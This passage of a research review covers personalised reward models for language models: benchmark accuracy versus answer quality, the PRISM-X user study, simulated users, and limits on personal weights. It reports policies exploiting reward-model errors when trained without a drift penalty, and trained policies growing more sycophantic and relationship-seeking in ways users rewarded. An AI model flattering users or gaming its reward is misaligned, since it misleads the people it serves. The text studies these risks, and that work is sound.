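| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The least accurate reward model produced the second-best answers in both selection and training. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality is 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. With six models, chance alone typically gives correlations of about 0.45, positive or negative. These results don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts results in use, though it did better than two earlier benchmarks, whose correlations were 0.14 or lower.

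In the last two columns, selection improved on the starting policy with every reward model, but training made the answers worse with two of the six. The team trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the policy could exploit the reward model's errors. Selection limits the damage because it can only return answers that the starting policy would write.

### Asking the original raters

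Unlike these tests, PRISM-X asked users whether they liked their answers. In September 2025, its 530 returning PRISM participants from 52 countries each compared four models blind.

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The prompted model was an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose instructions contained either the participant's demographic facts or those facts plus a summary of their preferences by GPT-4o.
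- The pooled policy was the base model trained on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The personal policy was the base model trained on the same choices, with learned vectors for each participant.

Participants held one conversation on a topic of their choice, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had covered all but the last. Participants wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers and picked their favourite. They continued with each model for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the conversations and said what they would pay for each model.

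| | Base | Prompted | Pooled policy | Personal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer picked as favourite | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Rating out of 100, relative to base | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Hypothetical weekly payment, relative to base | 0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |
| Length of first answer, in characters | 306 | 262 | 355 | 355 |

Training on people's choices clearly helped, including in conversations about wellbeing. But the pooled policy achieved three-quarters of the personal policy's gain in ratings. When a participant's favourite first answer came from one of these two policies, it was the personal policy's 53% of the time. The personal policy's 1.5-point lead in ratings was statistically significant. The differences in first picks and payments narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in final rankings was far from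 significant.

Even this small lead may not come from personalisation, because the personal policy also had extra parameters and a different training loss, either of which could have improved it for everyone. The study could have tested this by giving participants the same policy with someone else's vectors, or with the generic set, but neither was among the four models. In the earlier re-analysis of PRISM, swapping weights between participants made almost no difference to predictions.

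When shown the description of a good AI system they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, so old data are probably not the main reason for the small lead. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled policy may already adapt to people based on what they ask, since people who raise similar topics may like similar answers.

Answer length explains some of the other results. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant picked the first answer. At that rate, the prompted model's shorter answers would lower its odds to 0.82 times the base model's, and the actual figure was 0.80. The personal policy's longer answers would raise its odds to 1.25 times the base model's, but the actual figure was 1.46. The pooled and personal policies wrote first answers of the same average length, so length doesn't explain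 the difference between them.

Participants gave the prompted model an average of 52 points when it had only their demographic facts and 59 when it also had a summary, compared with 65 for the personal policy. The prompted model's poor result doesn't rule out written descriptions, because both Llama models were far weaker than the best models of late 2026 and the team did not optimise the prompts.

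### How far simulated users agreed with the participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and self-descriptions. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models. The participants' ratings provide a benchmark, because people who rate four conversations and also rank them do not always put the same one first.

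| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant's ranking | Kendall's τ with the participant's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Across all participants, the simulated and real scores for the four models had a correlation of at least 0.98. With only four models, this mostly reflects the large gap between the two trained on PRISM and the two that were not. When given the real conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled policy above the personal one, the reverse of the participants' order. Simulated users can therefore detect a large average improvement but miss the smaller difference that matters for personalisation.

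Simulated users also behaved differently from real ones. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model shown first as best 45% of the time and the model shown last as best 7% of the time. Participants ranked the model in each position as best between 23% and 29% of the time. Real users rarely flattered the model, averaging 1.2 out of 10 for flattery, while simulated users averaged 3.4. Simulated users also favoured familiar policy debates and avoided subjects such as abortion. Better simulators exist, but developers should check them against real people before using them to choose between personal and pooled policies.

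### Flattery, entrenched views, privacy and safety

Three of the PRISM-X researchers, Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen and Scott Hale, had written with Paul Röttger in 2024 about the benefits, risks and bounds of personalisation. PRISM-X measures one risk, flattery. On scales of 1 to 10, a language model scored the two policies trained on PRISM 0.50 points higher than the other models for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) and 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship. It also scored them 0.46 points higher for specificity.

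After adjusting for length, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 for each point of relationship-seeking. Multiplying these by the change in each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together may therefore account for nearly as much of the improvement as specificity. Sycophancy also built up during conversations, as more of it from either side predicted more from the other in the next turn.

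These figures combine the pooled and personal policies, so they are evidence against training on people's immediate choices in general. A personal reward could reduce flattery for users who consistently reject it, but it could also increase flattery for those who like it most.

Personalisation could reinforce existing views in the same way. Suppose that, 60% of the time, a user picks the answer that agrees with them, which gives a reward gap of 0.41 between agreeing and disagreeing answers. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, a policy trained with a penalty weight τ of 0.1 will agree 98% of the time. The user then rarely sees a disagreeing answer, so their later choices can hardly show that they have changed their mind. *One Adapts to Any* warns that personal rewards may amplify extreme preferences like this. PRISM-X participants spent less than an hour on the study on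 average, which is too short to show whether anyone's views hardened.

The loss of safety and accuracy is easier to measure. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of a reward model for each user, starting from one trained for safety and reasoning, and tested the copies on a general benchmark. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalisation tax. The large losses occurred with two datasets of simulated users, while scores stayed largely stable with five real raters of Reddit summaries. Further training on data with few safety or reasoning examples can also damage a pooled model, so personalisation may not cause the whole loss. The benchmark only tested how reward models score answers, so it doesn't show how often users would receive unsafe ones.

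Privacy is at risk even if the developer removes user IDs. *One Adapts to Any* points out that a model may still memorise private information and reveal it in its answers. User weights can also be sensitive. For example, if a shared reward feature measures appeals to faith, a high weight on it suggests that the user is religious.

### Limits on what can be personalised

One reply to these objections is to personalise only part of the reward. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could easily add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality, although they did not test this. If everyone has the same weights v on these fixed features g, the reward becomes

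r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y) + v · g(x, y).

Even if v is fixed, a strong personal taste can outweigh it. Suppose an unsafe answer scores 1 lower on safety than a safe one, and safety has a weight of 2. If the unsafe answer also scores 0.5 higher on bluntness, a user with a weight of 5 on bluntness gets that answer, because it gains 2.5 for bluntness and loses only 2 for safety. Limiting the size of personal weights prevents this. If they are nonnegative and sum to 1, as in LoRe, and every personal feature lies between 0 and 1, the personal part of the reward can differ by at most 1 between two answers. The safe answer in this example then always gets the higher reward, because it gains 2 for safety.

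*One Adapts to Any* suggests keeping personal rewards within set limits during training, or using a shared safety model to filter out unsafe answers. A filter is easy to combine with best-of-n selection because it can remove unsafe answers before the personal reward ranks the rest. Both remedies depend on an accurate safety score.

Developers could also forbid personal weights on some features, such as agreement with the user's political views. To do this, they need to know what each feature measures, but learned features have no names, and attempts to label them have given unstable results. One feature may also mix warmth, which is harmless to personalise, with agreement, which is not. Features that developers choose and name in advance are easier to restrict, but they may miss tastes that nobody thought of.

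Adapting to a new user requires fitting only a few weights, which Barreto and colleagues point out could be done on the user's device with little computing power. This would help privacy because the user's choices would never have to leave the device. The weights would still have to, unless the device also selected the answers.

Users can also decide what the system may learn from. PRISM-X participants rated six ways of personalising for usefulness, comfort and how much control they left the user. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as ratings of answers and stated preferences, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from other information averaged 53, with psychological traits and physical responses rated lowest and chat history in between. These ratings favour user weights fitted to explicit choices over user context inferred without asking.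 But all the participants had twice volunteered to rate AI answers for a study, so they may mind giving ratings less than most users do.
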